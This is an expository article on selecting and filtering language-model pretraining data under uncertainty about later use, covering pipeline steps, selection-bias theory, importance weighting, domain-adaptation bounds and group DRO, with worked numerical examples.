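# Curating Training Data When the Conditions of Use Are Partly Unknown

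## Data curation and the uncertainty about later use

Data curation turns a raw collection of material, which practitioners call the pool, into the data an AI system learns from. It includes collecting, filtering, removing duplicates and deciding how much weight to give each source. For language models, the pool is mostly a web crawl, a mass download of public web pages, and developers discard most of it.

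Developers curate training data before anyone has used the system. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one example in unusual detail. A team led from the Allen Institute for AI wanted to build general-purpose language models that anyone could download and adapt. It took 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, up to the end of 2024, and kept only those with English text. It sorted these by topic and quality score, then set the proportions of the topics according to how well small trial models did on a set of tests. The team could not know who would download the finished models, what languages users would write in, what they would ask about, or in what year they would ask it.

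The team had tests and some example documents that it considered good. Together these amount to a target, which is the distribution or set of tasks that a selection method tries to serve, whether stated or implied. The target differs from the deployment distribution, which is the relative frequencies of the kinds of inputs that the system receives in use. Nobody has seen the deployment distribution at the time of curation, so every filter relies on a guess about it, and a wrong guess leaves too little data in areas where people will later rely on the system.

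### From crawl to training set

Pipelines differ in order and detail, but most current ones for text go through the same steps.

Curation starts with a web crawl. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) reported that Common Crawl held around 250 billion pages and was adding three to five billion each month. Even an unfiltered crawl is a selection, because it contains only what people chose to publish and the crawler could reach.

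Next, a program has to extract the text from each page's code, leaving behind menus, adverts and footers. In *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025), researchers got about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) per crawl by taking all the text on every page, and 45 billion with Trafilatura, a tool that discards the clutter. Stricter extraction seems to produce better models on average. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, trained otherwise identical models on the output of three extractors. The models trained on text from the two stricter extractors scored 24.1 and 24.5 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, while the model trained on Common Crawl's own ready-made text scored 20.7. But an extractor can also lose useful content, which no later step can restore. Reflection AI wrote its own extractor because, according to its *Beam Model Technical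 Report* (2026), open-source ones often corrupt or drop mathematics and program code.

The next step is language identification. A small classifier estimates the probability that each page is in a given language, such as English, and the developers keep pages that score above a chosen cutoff. Albalak and colleagues report that the makers of one English dataset, C4, used a cutoff of 0.99, while those of a later one, Dolma, used 0.5 and still removed 61.7% of web pages. A strict cutoff also removes some English text, because the classifiers are biased against dialects such as African-American Vernacular English. Portuguese made up between 1.15% and 2.2% of the crawls that the Portuguese team measured, and an English-only pipeline removes practically all of that text.

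Hand-written rules come next. A widely copied set discards documents that have fewer than 50 or more than 100,000 words, too many symbols per word, or too many repeated lines. Albalak and colleagues point out that using each such rule means assuming that the text the model later handles will have the same surface traits. A rule that suits one kind of text can fail on another. One team kept code files only if letters made up 15% to 65% of their characters, which is sensible for code but would discard many books. Word lists meant to catch obscenity can also catch legal and medical pages. For Olmo 3, the rules and the English filter together cut the 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion.

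Removing duplicates shrank that collection by another three quarters, to 9.7 billion documents. The team first removed exact copies, which made up 67% of the collection, then near-copies, and then long passages that recurred across documents. Deduplication also changes how often texts appear, because a text that thousands of sites had copied now counts once. Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge that the number of copies is a weak sign of quality, but they discard it so that they can add repetition back later where they want it. Teams disagree about how much to deduplicate. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes removing near-copies only within each snapshot of the web, because the company found that pages that persist across snapshots are more likely to contain relevant facts.

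The next step is to filter with a quality classifier, a small model that scores documents by how closely they resemble chosen "good" examples. Li and colleagues kept the top tenth. The Olmo 3 team divided its pages into 24 topics and each topic into 20 quality bands, so that it could drop the lowest bands and repeat the highest up to seven times.

The last step is choosing the mixture, which is the share of training data drawn from each domain (a named group of data such as code, news or encyclopedia text). Web pages make up 76.1% of the Olmo 3 mixture, academic PDFs 13.6%, code 6.9% and encyclopedia text 0.04%. Reflection AI, which was building a model for coding and reasoning, chose 35% English web text, 35% code, 24% science and technical text, and 5% web text in all other languages combined.

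Developers increasingly compute what share of the training data each source or topic should get. The Olmo 3 team trained many tiny models, each on a different random mixture, and fitted a formula that predicts test results from the shares. It then searched for the mixture with the best predicted average. For web topics, the search sharply increased the shares of science and software. The average result improved, but results on 13 of 54 tasks got worse. When the team instead used tests weighted towards mathematics or coding, the procedure produced a different mixture.

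Poolside used a similar method with most of the weight on coding. In a trial with a 3-billion-parameter model, the optimized mixture raised the score on one of the targeted coding tests by 43% relative to a hand-made mixture. Scores also rose on held-out benchmarks, which were not used to choose the data, such as LiveCodeBench (up 39%) and BigCodeBench (up 16%). Scores on four commonsense reasoning tests fell by between 0.9% and 6.8%. The held-out gains are evidence that the method did more than fit its own tests, but those two benchmarks also measure coding, so they are weak evidence about subjects the method did not target.

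### How much of the pool survives

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) re-measured the pipeline of Li and colleagues, whose pool holds 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl before 2023. They counted the tokens left after applying some filters alone and then after applying the cumulative stages.

| Applied to the pool | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| Stop-word filter alone (at least two occurrences of common English words such as "the" and "of") | 50.4% |
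| Repetition filter alone | 45.3% |
| English filter alone | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb-style cleaning (all of the above and similar rules) | 13% |
| Full pipeline (cleaning, removal of duplicates, quality classifier) | 2.1% |

If the three single filters worked independently, about 6% of the text would pass all three. But 13% passes those three and several more, so the filters must largely remove the same pages. A page in Turkish, for example, would fail both the English filter and the stop-word filter. The final figure depends somewhat on how one counts. Li and colleagues report keeping 3.8 trillion of 240 trillion tokens, or 1.6%. Duplicates may explain part of the gap, since Mohri and colleagues used a random sample of about 670 million tokens, which would rarely include both a page and its copy.

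An overall share does not show which kinds of text survive filtering. Reflection AI ran the standard cleaning rules, at their usual thresholds, over the mathematics, code and science pages it had selected for its own model. The rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in each group, roughly 1.8 trillion in all, or 13% of the unique text in the final mixture. A pipeline can therefore look reasonable on ordinary prose while removing most of the text on a subject. The company made this measurement on pages that its own classifiers had picked, so it is not an estimate of how much good technical text such rules remove from the web in general. Reflection AI avoided the loss by first sorting pages by subject and then writing separate filters for each, which it could do because it already knew that it wanted technical text.

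### What developers can know about later use

That foreknowledge is a matter of degree, and three states are worth separating.

In the easiest case, the developers know the deployment distribution and have a sample from it. For example, an insurer that wants software to sort its incoming letters has last year's letters. The developers can then select training data that resemble the sample, which Albalak and colleagues call distribution matching. The sample gives them a target, though next year's letters may differ from it.

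Developers often know only that use will fall within a set of possibilities. A firm may be sure that customers will use its model for coding, mathematics and general questions but not know in what proportions. Poolside's optimization is an example. The team named five groups of capabilities and chose a weight for each rather than measuring it. Developers can also look for data that work tolerably well under every possibility in the set, which is the idea behind distributionally robust optimization.

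Some later uses may also be unforeseen, so curators cannot list them or give them weight. Poolside gives this as a reason for training on large amounts of web text, which covers topics, formats and styles that would be "infeasible to curate or enumerate manually". The company therefore moved from strict filtering towards ranking for its second model. It now rejects only the 25.8% of web samples that it scores as noise and samples the rest at rates that depend on their scores, so some mediocre pages stay in.

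General-purpose models belong mostly to the last two states. Their makers release them to anyone, people find uses for them afterward, and other firms build products on them that the makers never see. Albalak and colleagues observe that the target is fairly well defined for a model with a specific task and "much less defined" for general-purpose pretraining, the long first stage of training on broad text. Time adds more unknowns. Olmo 3, for example, appeared in late 2025 with encyclopedia text from March 2023.

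General-purpose developers do have some samples of real use. The Olmo 3 team used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, both as examples of good text for its quality classifier and as an evaluation. Such logs help, but they record what users asked of an earlier system, so they contain little from people who found that system useless for their purpose or had never heard of it.

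### Selection bias, distribution shift and coverage

Selection bias is a systematic difference between the selected data and the population they are meant to represent, so whether a dataset has it depends on which population is meant. Anyone with the raw crawl can measure bias relative to that pool by comparing the data before and after selection. The bias that matters to users is relative to the deployment distribution, and nobody can measure it until the system is in use.

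Distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution (the relative frequencies of kinds of examples in the data the model learns from) and the deployment distribution. Write x for an input and y for the right answer to it. The standard division into three kinds depends on which part of their joint distribution changes:

- In covariate shift the inputs x change in frequency, while the right answer to a given input stays the same. A model trained on edited articles receives hasty messages full of typing errors.
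- In label shift the answers y change in frequency, while the inputs that go with each answer look as they did before. A spam filter trained on mail that was half spam goes to work in an office where one message in a hundred is spam.
- In concept shift the relation between the two changes, so that the same input now has a different right answer. "Who is the prime minister?" is an example after any change of government.

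More than one kind of distribution shift can happen at once, and curation can cause or worsen each kind. A filter that discards informal writing causes covariate shift if users write informally. A crawl that ends in 2022 makes concept shift likely for questions about current affairs.

Coverage is a more basic condition, met when every kind of input that occurs in deployment also occurs in the training data, however rarely. If encyclopedia text makes up only 0.04% of a mixture, a developer who finds that it matters can give it more weight. Importance weighting does this formally by weighting each example by the ratio of its probability in deployment to its probability in the training data, but it cannot add weight to a kind of input that has no training examples. A model may still handle such an input by generalizing from similar kinds, but how well it will do so is much harder to predict.

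A filtering rule can remove a rare subject that a random sample would keep. Suppose that one document in a million in a pool of 200 billion concerns some obscure repair manual or minor legal procedure, which makes 200,000 documents. A random draw of 2.1% would keep about 4,200 of them, give or take a hundred or so, and the subject's share of the data would stay about the same. A rule that rejects short lines or dense symbols might keep none, if such documents tend to have those features. Enlarging the pool makes the random error relatively smaller but doesn't reduce the rule's error, because the rule wrongly rejects the same kinds of pages however many are added. Applying several such rules in sequence can compound the loss, and since many teams copy the same rules, different datasets can be missing the same subjects.

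There is also a case for deliberate selection. A random sample of the web reproduces its contents, including spam, and doesn't match the conditions in which any model will be used. When developers know something about what users need, selection can bring the data closer to those needs. It also leaves a written rule and a set of rejected documents, so others can inspect the decision and reverse it, which is seldom possible for pages that a crawler never visited. Albalak and colleagues note that nearly all rule-based filters remove everything beyond a threshold, but that letting some low-scoring documents through at random could protect rare kinds of document.

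Several kinds of evidence bear on how much this matters in practice. Theory can show which errors a selection method causes and which of them more data will not fix, provided its assumptions hold. Audits of filters show what the filters remove from the pool, but not whether removing it makes a model worse. Controlled training experiments, with text or images, change only the data, so they can establish cause and effect on the tests the experimenters thought to run. Safety experiments do the same for dangerous knowledge and for requests that the training examples do not cover. Reports from deployed systems are the only source that can reveal failures nobody thought to test for, but they rarely isolate the training data as the cause.

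## Theory: what selecting data does to a learner

Statisticians and economists worked out a theory of biased samples long before anyone filtered a web crawl, and most of it rests on one device. Give every example in the pool an indicator S, which is 1 if the example enters the training set and 0 if it doesn't. The learner sees only the examples with S = 1, so it learns from the distribution p(x, y | S=1), where x is the input and y the right answer. Bayes' rule relates this to the pool:

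p(x, y | S=1) = p(x, y) × P(S=1 | x, y) / P(S=1)

Selection multiplies the frequency of each kind of example by that kind's survival rate and divides it by the average survival rate. The effect on a learner depends on whether the survival rate varies only with the input or also with the answer.

Economists were the first to face the harder case, in which the outcome itself affects whether it is observed. *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1979) applies its method to women's labor supply. Researchers observe wages only for women who have jobs, and women who could earn little are less likely to take one. Among the women in the sample, the part of the wage that the model leaves unexplained therefore no longer averages zero, and its average varies with the characteristics used to predict wages. An ordinary regression omits this average and wrongly attributes its effect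 to those characteristics. To correct this, Heckman estimates how likely each person is to enter the sample and adds a term computed from that estimate to the regression.

The remedy works only for linear regression. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, restated the problem for classifiers and divided it into cases by what S depends on. If S depends on neither x nor y, the selected data are a random sample. If S depends only on x, some inputs become rarer, but p(y | x, S=1) = p(y | x), so a learner can still learn the right answer to each input from the examples that remain. If S depends only on y, the proportions of the answers change, but standard corrections exist. If S depends on both, Zadrozny argues, no learner can learn the relation between x and y from the selected sample alone.

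The assumption that selection depends only on x can easily be wrong. Zadrozny gives the example of a model that predicts the side effects of a treatment. Doctors choose who receives the treatment, so the assumption holds only if x includes everything they took into account. People who filter text know their selection rule exactly, but that rule can also depend on more than x. A language model learns to predict later words (the answers) from earlier ones (the inputs), so a classifier that scores whole documents selects on both. If the same question appears on two forums, once with a polished reply and once with a hasty one, the filter may keep only the polished one. Developers often want this, but the model then learns how documents that pass the filter continue, which may differ from how documents in general continue.

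Selection on x alone can make a learner less accurate, and more data may not fix this. Zadrozny tested this on a public dataset of census records by making people under 30 nine times as likely to enter the training set, then measuring errors on an unbiased test set. For logistic regression, the gap in error between biased and unbiased training shrank as the samples grew. The gap remained for a soft-margin support vector machine, which draws a boundary while tolerating some mistakes. Naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent of one another, made more errors as its biased sample grew. Logistic regression models p(y | x) directly, and selection on x does not change p(y | x), whereas the output of the other two methods also depends on how common each input is.

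### Importance weighting

The standard correction follows from a short calculation. A developer wants a low average loss in deployment but can only average over training examples. If p(y | x) is the same in both places, then

average loss in deployment
= Σ p_deploy(x) p(y | x) loss(x, y)
= Σ p_train(x) p(y | x) × [p_deploy(x) / p_train(x)] × loss(x, y)
= average over the training distribution of w(x) × loss(x, y)

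with w(x) = p_deploy(x) / p_train(x), the importance weight. The derivation also shows what can go wrong. If p(y | x) changes between training and deployment, the second line no longer follows from the first. If some input occurs in deployment but never in training, the fraction divides by zero. And nobody can compute the fraction without knowing p_deploy.

Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, proved the version for selected samples. When selection depends only on x, the weight is P(S=1) / P(S=1 | x), and the weighted error on the selected sample then equals the true error on average, provided that every example had some chance of selection. Their weights restore the distribution from which the sample came. For a curator that means the pool, and the pool is not the deployment distribution either. The full weight is a product:

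w(x) = [p_pool(x) / p_train(x)] × [p_deploy(x) / p_pool(x)]

Anyone who has kept the pool can measure the factor that undoes the filter. The other factor is a guess about later use.

Suppose a pool is 90% group A documents and 10% group B, and a filter keeps 50% of A and 5% of B. The remaining A documents make up 45% of the original pool and the remaining B documents 0.5%, so B's share of the training data falls to 0.5/45.5, or 1.1%. If 30% of what users later bring to the system is of type B, the weights are 0.70/0.989 = 0.71 for A and 0.30/0.011 = 27.3 for B. The weight for B is the product of two factors: 9.1 corrects for the filter, and 3 corrects for B being more common in use than in the pool.

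Such weights give unbiased but noisy estimates, because a few documents have very large weights. The usual measure of the lost precision is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is roughly the number of unweighted examples drawn from deployment that would give the same precision. Here it is 11.5% of the nominal sample size. A million selected documents give only as much precision as about 115,000 drawn from deployment, because some 11,000 documents of type B have to represent nearly a third of all use. If the filter had kept A and B at the same rate, the weights would have been 0.78 and 3 and the effective sample size 69% of the nominal size, so most of the loss comes from the filter rather than from the unusual users.

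If the filter keeps no B, no weight for B exists. Normal practice is close to this extreme, because a filter with a fixed cutoff gives each document a survival probability of exactly 1 or 0, and every rejected document therefore violates the condition that Cortes and colleagues need. Weighting can then work only at the level of groups, by using the B documents that passed to represent those that failed. They may represent them poorly, since the two groups differ in what the filter measures. Sampling low-scoring documents at a reduced rate, as Poolside does above its noise threshold, keeps their probabilities above zero, so a later developer can reweight the ones that remain.

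Estimating the weights adds its own error. Cortes and colleagues describe estimating them by counting. If a group appears n times in the pool and m times in the selected sample, its survival rate is about m/n. These counts are small for rare groups. With 1,000 pool documents of type B, a 5% survival rate leaves about 50, give or take 7, so the estimated weight can easily be off by 14%. Cortes and colleagues also show that, for a family of regularized methods (which penalize model complexity), the change in loss is at most a constant times the distance between the estimated and exact weights. A stronger penalty makes the constant smaller. In *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, Liu and Ziebart (2014) point to large estimation errors from finite samples when selection is strong, and propose a worst-case method instead.

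### When selection depends on the answer

Now suppose the filter's treatment of B depends on y, the label the model has to predict. In B, y is 1 for 40% of documents and 0 for the rest, and the filter keeps 2% of those with label 1 and 7% of those with label 0. It still keeps 5% of B overall (0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 7%), so the survival rates of the two groups, the weights and the effective sample are the same as before. But only 16% (0.8/5) of the selected B documents have label 1.

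Weighting on x cannot correct this. It multiplies every B document by 27.3 whatever its label, so the share of B documents with label 1 stays at 16%, and the model learns that rate instead of the true 40%. More data selected in the same way would only bring the estimate closer to 16%. An audit that compared survival rates by group would show that B is underrepresented, and the auditors might conclude that a larger weight was enough.

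Weights that depend on both x and y would work. Dividing by 2% and 7% respectively brings the share back to 40%. But calculating those two rates requires the labels of the documents the filter rejected. *Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples* (2019) warns that in many practical situations selection is far too complex for anyone to write down the right weights. Heckman could not observe the wages of women without jobs, but curators can label a random sample of the rejected documents if they have kept them.

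### How far error can rise in deployment

Suppose a developer does no weighting and simply deploys the model. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bounded the error that can result when a classifier chooses between two answers. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier h in the class under consideration satisfies

error_deploy(h) ≤ error_train(h) + ½D + 4√[(2V log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m] + λ

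- error_train(h) is how often h errs on fresh inputs from the training distribution. This is the part that training reduces and that an ordinary test set measures.
- ½D is the mismatch between the two kinds of input, as far as it matters to this class. Take any two classifiers in the class and compare how often they disagree on training inputs with how often they disagree on deployment inputs. The largest such difference over all pairs is ½D, here measured on samples.
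- The square root is the price of measuring D from m unlabeled inputs from each distribution. V is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different patterns the class can fit.
- λ is the sum of the two error rates, in training and in deployment, of the single classifier that does best on both together. If λ is large, no one classifier in the class suits both places, and training data alone cannot lead to a good one.

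In the A/B example, for a class that can tell A from B, the mismatch ½D is 30% − 1.1%, or about 29 percentage points. A model that is always right on A and always wrong on B has an error of 1.1% on the training distribution and 30% in deployment, which is the most the bound permits when λ is zero and the samples are large. A developer who tested this model only on data that had passed the same filter would measure its accuracy as 98.9%.

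The bound has little numerical use for large networks. If V were a billion, m would have to reach roughly a trillion before the square-root term fell below 1, the highest possible error rate. The bound also covers only right-or-wrong classification, though *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) introduces a distance that suits other loss functions. The list of quantities that have to be small still applies.

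Developers can estimate D without labels. Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs, and the worse it does, the smaller the mismatch. Such a classifier also estimates the ratio of the two densities, which is one way to understand a quality classifier. A few labeled examples from deployment help more. The learner can weight errors on those examples by α and errors on the rest by 1 − α, which multiplies the mismatch and λ terms by 1 − α. In the paper's experiments on classifying opinions in text, intermediate values of α beat both using either source alone and weighting every example equally. Both techniques require data from deployment, which a developer curating for a first release doesn't have.

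Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that an unchanged p(y | x) is not enough to make learning possible. They gave the learner labeled training data and unlabeled inputs from deployment, and examined three assumptions: that the two sets of inputs are similar, that some classifier in the hypothesis class does well on both, and that p(y | x) is the same in both. If either of the first two is dropped, no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed under the remaining assumptions.

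Suppose, for example, that the filter has removed all of B. Consider two possible worlds in which the A documents have the same labels but every B document has opposite labels. In each world, p(y | x) is the same in training and deployment. The training data contain only A documents, so they are identical in both worlds, and any algorithm produces the same model from them (or the same probability of each model, if it is randomized). The model's error rates on B in the two worlds add up to 100%, so in at least one world it is wrong on at least half of B. With B at 30% of use, the overall error in that world is at least 15%, however many A documents are collected.

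The same paper shows that two tasks can look identical to the learner even though weighting the training data towards the deployment inputs greatly improves the model in one and badly harms it in the other. The learner therefore cannot tell from the data whether weighting is safe. Strong assumptions make learning possible, but it may still require many examples. Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even when a small class contains a perfect classifier for the deployment task, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the space of possible inputs grows. Most of those examples can be unlabeled inputs from deployment, which saves the cost of labeling, but these too exist only once there are users.

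In practice, learning can still succeed when A and B are related in a way that lets a model carry over what it learned. Large language models do generalize to inputs that were not in their training data. This is consistent with the theorems, which imply that such success depends on facts about the subject matter that cannot be verified from the training set.

### When weighting is unnecessary, or has no effect

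Weighting can also be pointless, for two reasons. One goes back to *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000), which studied models fitted by maximum likelihood. It applies when the model is well specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters gives exactly the true p(y | x). *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024), a set of course slides, gives the short proof that weights are then unnecessary. At any single input, the true p(y | x) has the lowest expected log loss, because the excess loss of any other distribution is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. The true p(y | x) therefore also has the lowest average loss, however common each input is. Weights don't change this ideal solution and only add noise.

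Weighting the training data matters when a model has to trade errors on some inputs against errors on others. A straight line fitted to a curve, for example, must be wrong somewhere. It will be least wrong where the data are densest, so changing the weights moves the line.

Shimodaira's result held for very large samples and compared maximum likelihood only with its weighted variants. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) extended it to finite samples and all algorithms, showing that none beats unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Ge and colleagues argue that the result suits modern practice because very large models are approximately well specified. This is more an analogy than a theorem, because their proof also assumes that the training loss has a single minimum, which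 a neural network's loss does not. They also cite work in which the unweighted fit is provably worse for some highly flexible models, and they show that weighting is optimal for certain misspecified ones.

Filtering can still harm a flexible model by increasing the amount of data it needs. In the bound of Ge and colleagues, the excess loss is proportional to Tr(I_deploy × I_train⁻¹) / n, where n is the number of training examples and the matrices I_deploy and I_train measure how much an average input from each distribution reveals about the parameters. If the model has one parameter for A and another for B, the trace is the sum of the two importance weights, 0.71 + 27.3, or about 28, compared with 2 if there were no shift. The developer doesn't have to weight the examples, but needs about 14 times as many of them to reach the same accuracy.

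The other reason concerns how networks train. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 small photographs, and multiplied the loss on one class or the other by weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the network labeled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear effect. For each of 17 weightings, the paper took the majority label from nine networks with different random starts. On average, 82% of the weightings agreed on a test image's label. Among networks with the same loss weights but different random starts, an average of 78% agreed, so changing the loss weights by a factor of thousands mattered no more than changing the random start.

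The reason is clearest for a linear classifier. Once it classifies every training example correctly, it can lower its loss further only by scaling up its parameters. This increases each example's margin, which is how far its score is on the correct side of the boundary. For a well-classified example, the loss is close to e^(−margin), so multiplying the loss by 27.3 has the same effect as reducing the margin by log 27.3, or about 3.3. As margins grow without limit, this fixed reduction becomes negligible, and the boundary ends up depending on the examples' positions and not their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later formalized a similar argument in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

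The experimental details fit this explanation. A penalty on large parameters, which stops the margins from growing, restored some of the weights' effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network without limiting the parameters, did not. The pattern recurred when BERT, a language model, was trained to judge whether two sentences were paraphrases. However, the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 passes through the training data to settle there, and developers usually stop after three or four.

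Byrd and Lipton's most useful finding for data curation is that removing images of one class from the training set shifted the networks towards the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. Deleting examples changes which positions the data occupy, and weighting the remaining examples can't restore the lost positions. So if a developer filters heavily and plans to correct the balance later with weights, only the filtering may have a lasting effect on a network trained to fit its data completely.

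Language-model pretraining is different. No model can predict every next word, so it never gets all its training examples right, and the Olmo 3 team repeated even its best web pages at most seven times. Weights should therefore matter, and recent evidence suggests that they do. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) trained 1.5-billion-parameter language models on two kinds of data in fixed proportions, 7:1 or 3:1, and multiplied the loss on the rarer kind by up to 7. At both proportions, doubling the rarer kind's weight improved results on both a test of general knowledge (MMLU) and a test of school mathematics (GSM8K). This is one model size and two tests, but it is hard to reconcile with the general claim that loss weights have no effect in large networks.

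The reason may be a new form of Shimodaira's. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) treats a model as having room for a finite number of skills. Domains compete for that room, so changing a domain's share of the data changes how much capacity it receives. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) adds model size to this account. Like the straight line fitted to the curve, a model short of capacity has to be wrong somewhere, and the data determine where. If that is right, a mixture chosen with small trial models may not suit a larger one, which has more room for what the small models had to leave out.

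### Recent theory in which discarding data helps

The results so far are about undoing the damage that selection does. Two recent papers describe conditions under which training on a selected subset works better than training on all the data. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) analyzes a deliberately simple setting. Each input is a list of N random numbers, and the right answer depends on which side of a flat boundary the input falls. The curator has their own boundary, which may differ from the true one, and calls an example hard if it lies close to that boundary and easy if it lies far away. A linear model then trains on the examples the curator keeps.

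When the curator's boundary is the true one and the P examples far outnumber the N dimensions, training on every example with a squared loss gives an error that shrinks like √(N/P). Keeping only the 2N hardest examples makes the error shrink like N/P, which is the best possible rate. In 40 dimensions, the size in Dohmatob's simulations, the curator keeps 80 examples. If those came from a pool of 40,000, the error would be on the order of 0.1% instead of 3%, ignoring constants.

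When data are scarce relative to N, a curator whose boundary is nearly right should instead keep an intermediate share of the easiest examples. In the case Dohmatob shows where the curator's boundary lies at a substantial angle to the true one, any pruning makes the results worse, so it is best to use all the data. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, that pruning can beat using all the data when computing power or label quality is limited, and supports it with experiments on the ImageNet collection of photographs.

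These results are consistent with the older theory. Dohmatob's curator selects on x alone, which leaves the relation between inputs and labels unchanged, and the gain comes from concentrating on inputs near the boundary. The test inputs come from the same distribution as the pool, so there is no existing covariate shift for pruning to worsen. The result shows how little data can be enough when the curator already understands the task. A developer who doesn't know the task is more like the curator with the misplaced boundary. Dohmatob shows that such a curator should discard nothing when data is scarce, but doesn't show this for plentiful data.

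The density ratios used for weighting are hard to estimate for inputs as complex as text or images. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) proposes estimating them in a learned representation, a shorter list of numbers that summarizes each input. If the summary preserves what matters for the answer, the error shrinks at a rate that depends on the length of the summary rather than the much larger size of the input. The method had the highest average accuracy of four variants across six datasets. It makes better use of a deployment sample but still needs one to compare with the training inputs.

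### Which shift will occur

Every formula above takes the deployment distribution as an input. For the filtered A/B data, with 1.1% of documents of type B, different guesses about use give very different results:

| Share of B in deployment | Weight on B | Effective sample | Mismatch term ½D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6 | 88% | 0.04 |
| 10% (as in the pool) | 9.1 | 58% | 0.09 |
| 30% | 27.3 | 11.5% | 0.29 |
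| 50% | 45.5 | 4.3% | 0.49 |

At 5% the filter has done little harm and a mild correction is enough. At 50% a correction is barely feasible. The training set is the same in every row, so the developer cannot determine which row to use by analyzing it. Choosing a row that is too high or too low does harm. For example, a model with limited capacity that is trained for 50% but used at 5% loses accuracy on A to serve users who are mostly absent. Worst-case training hedges across several rows, but someone still has to decide which rows to include.

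The table also depends on someone having thought to divide the documents into A and B. Group A might contain a kind of document that the filter removed entirely and that nobody counted separately. A's survival rate would still be 50% and its weight 0.71, and no row would show that anything was missing.

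## Methods for choosing data without a known target

A developer who cannot tell which conditions of use will occur can still choose training data by other criteria. Researchers have developed methods that prepare for the worst case within a list of domains, favor the domains where the model is learning fastest, pick documents that differ from one another, or adjust the data after users have tried the model. Each method replaces the unknown deployment distribution with something measurable, and so makes its own assumption about later use.

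### Preparing for the worst case

Suppose a developer has divided the data into domains, and write L_i(θ) for the loss on domain i of a model with parameters θ. Ordinary training minimizes the average of these losses, weighted by each domain's share of the data. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization over groups), which Sagawa and co-authors developed for neural networks in 2020, instead solves

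min over θ, max over p, of Σ p_i L_i(θ)

where the weights p_i are never negative and add up to 1. For a fixed model, the maximum puts all the weight on the domain with the highest loss, so training lowers the loss of whichever domain is worst. This gives a guarantee that doesn't require knowing p_deploy. If the inputs in deployment are any mixture of the listed domains, the loss in deployment is an average of the L_i, and an average cannot exceed its largest term.

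At each step, the algorithm measures the loss on a batch from each domain, multiplies each domain's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then adjusts the model slightly to reduce the weighted loss. A domain with a high loss gains weight over successive steps, so the model learns more from it until another domain has the highest loss.

Memorization undermines this procedure. Once a large network fits every training example, its loss is close to zero in every domain, so training loss no longer identifies the worst domain, even if errors on new inputs differ widely between domains. Sagawa and co-authors therefore stressed that group DRO needs regularization, such as a strong penalty on large parameters. The effect of Byrd and Lipton's loss weights faded for much the same reason, and a similar penalty partly restored it.

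In language-model pretraining, the domain with the highest loss may simply be the least predictable one. Some text is harder to predict than other text however well a model has learned it. Code, for example, is full of fixed patterns, which make it easier to predict than conversation. The usual remedy is to train a reference model first and use the excess loss, which is the model's loss on a domain minus the reference model's loss there.

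An invented example shows how much this matters. A reference model reaches a loss of 1.0 on code and 3.0 on dialogue, and a developer has to choose between three mixtures:

| Mixture | Loss on code | Loss on dialogue | Average loss | Worst loss | Worst excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 1.05 | 3.6 | 2.325 | 3.6 | 0.6 (dialogue) |
| M2 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 2.35 | 3.3 | 0.4 (code) |
| M3 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 2.55 | 3.1 | 1.0 (code) |

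Minimizing the average loss selects M1, minimizing the worst loss selects M3, and minimizing the worst excess loss selects M2. Dialogue has the higher loss under every mixture, so the worst-loss rule ignores code. It would still select M3 if M3's loss on code rose to 3.0. Subtracting the reference losses puts the two domains on a comparable scale. This doesn't change which mixture has the lowest average loss, because it lowers all three averages by 2.0.

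A developer who knew what share of use would be dialogue could choose the option with the lowest loss, which is M1 below 54%, M2 between 54% and 75%, and M3 above that. When the share is unknown, M2 is the cautious choice because its loss is never more than 0.35 above the lowest of the three, while M1's can be 0.5 above it and M3's 0.95.

The choice also depends on the reference model, whose losses serve as estimates of how well a model could do on each domain. If the reference model had learned dialogue badly and its loss there had been 3.5, M1's excess loss on dialogue would be 0.1 instead of 0.6, and the worst-excess rule would pick M1.

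DoReMi applied excess loss to choosing pretraining mixtures. As Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a developer trains a reference model, then trains a small proxy model using group DRO on the excess losses. The proxy's domain weights, averaged over its training, become the mixture for the full-size model. Using a small proxy saves a great deal of computing, but it assumes that a mixture that is good for a small model is also good for a large one.

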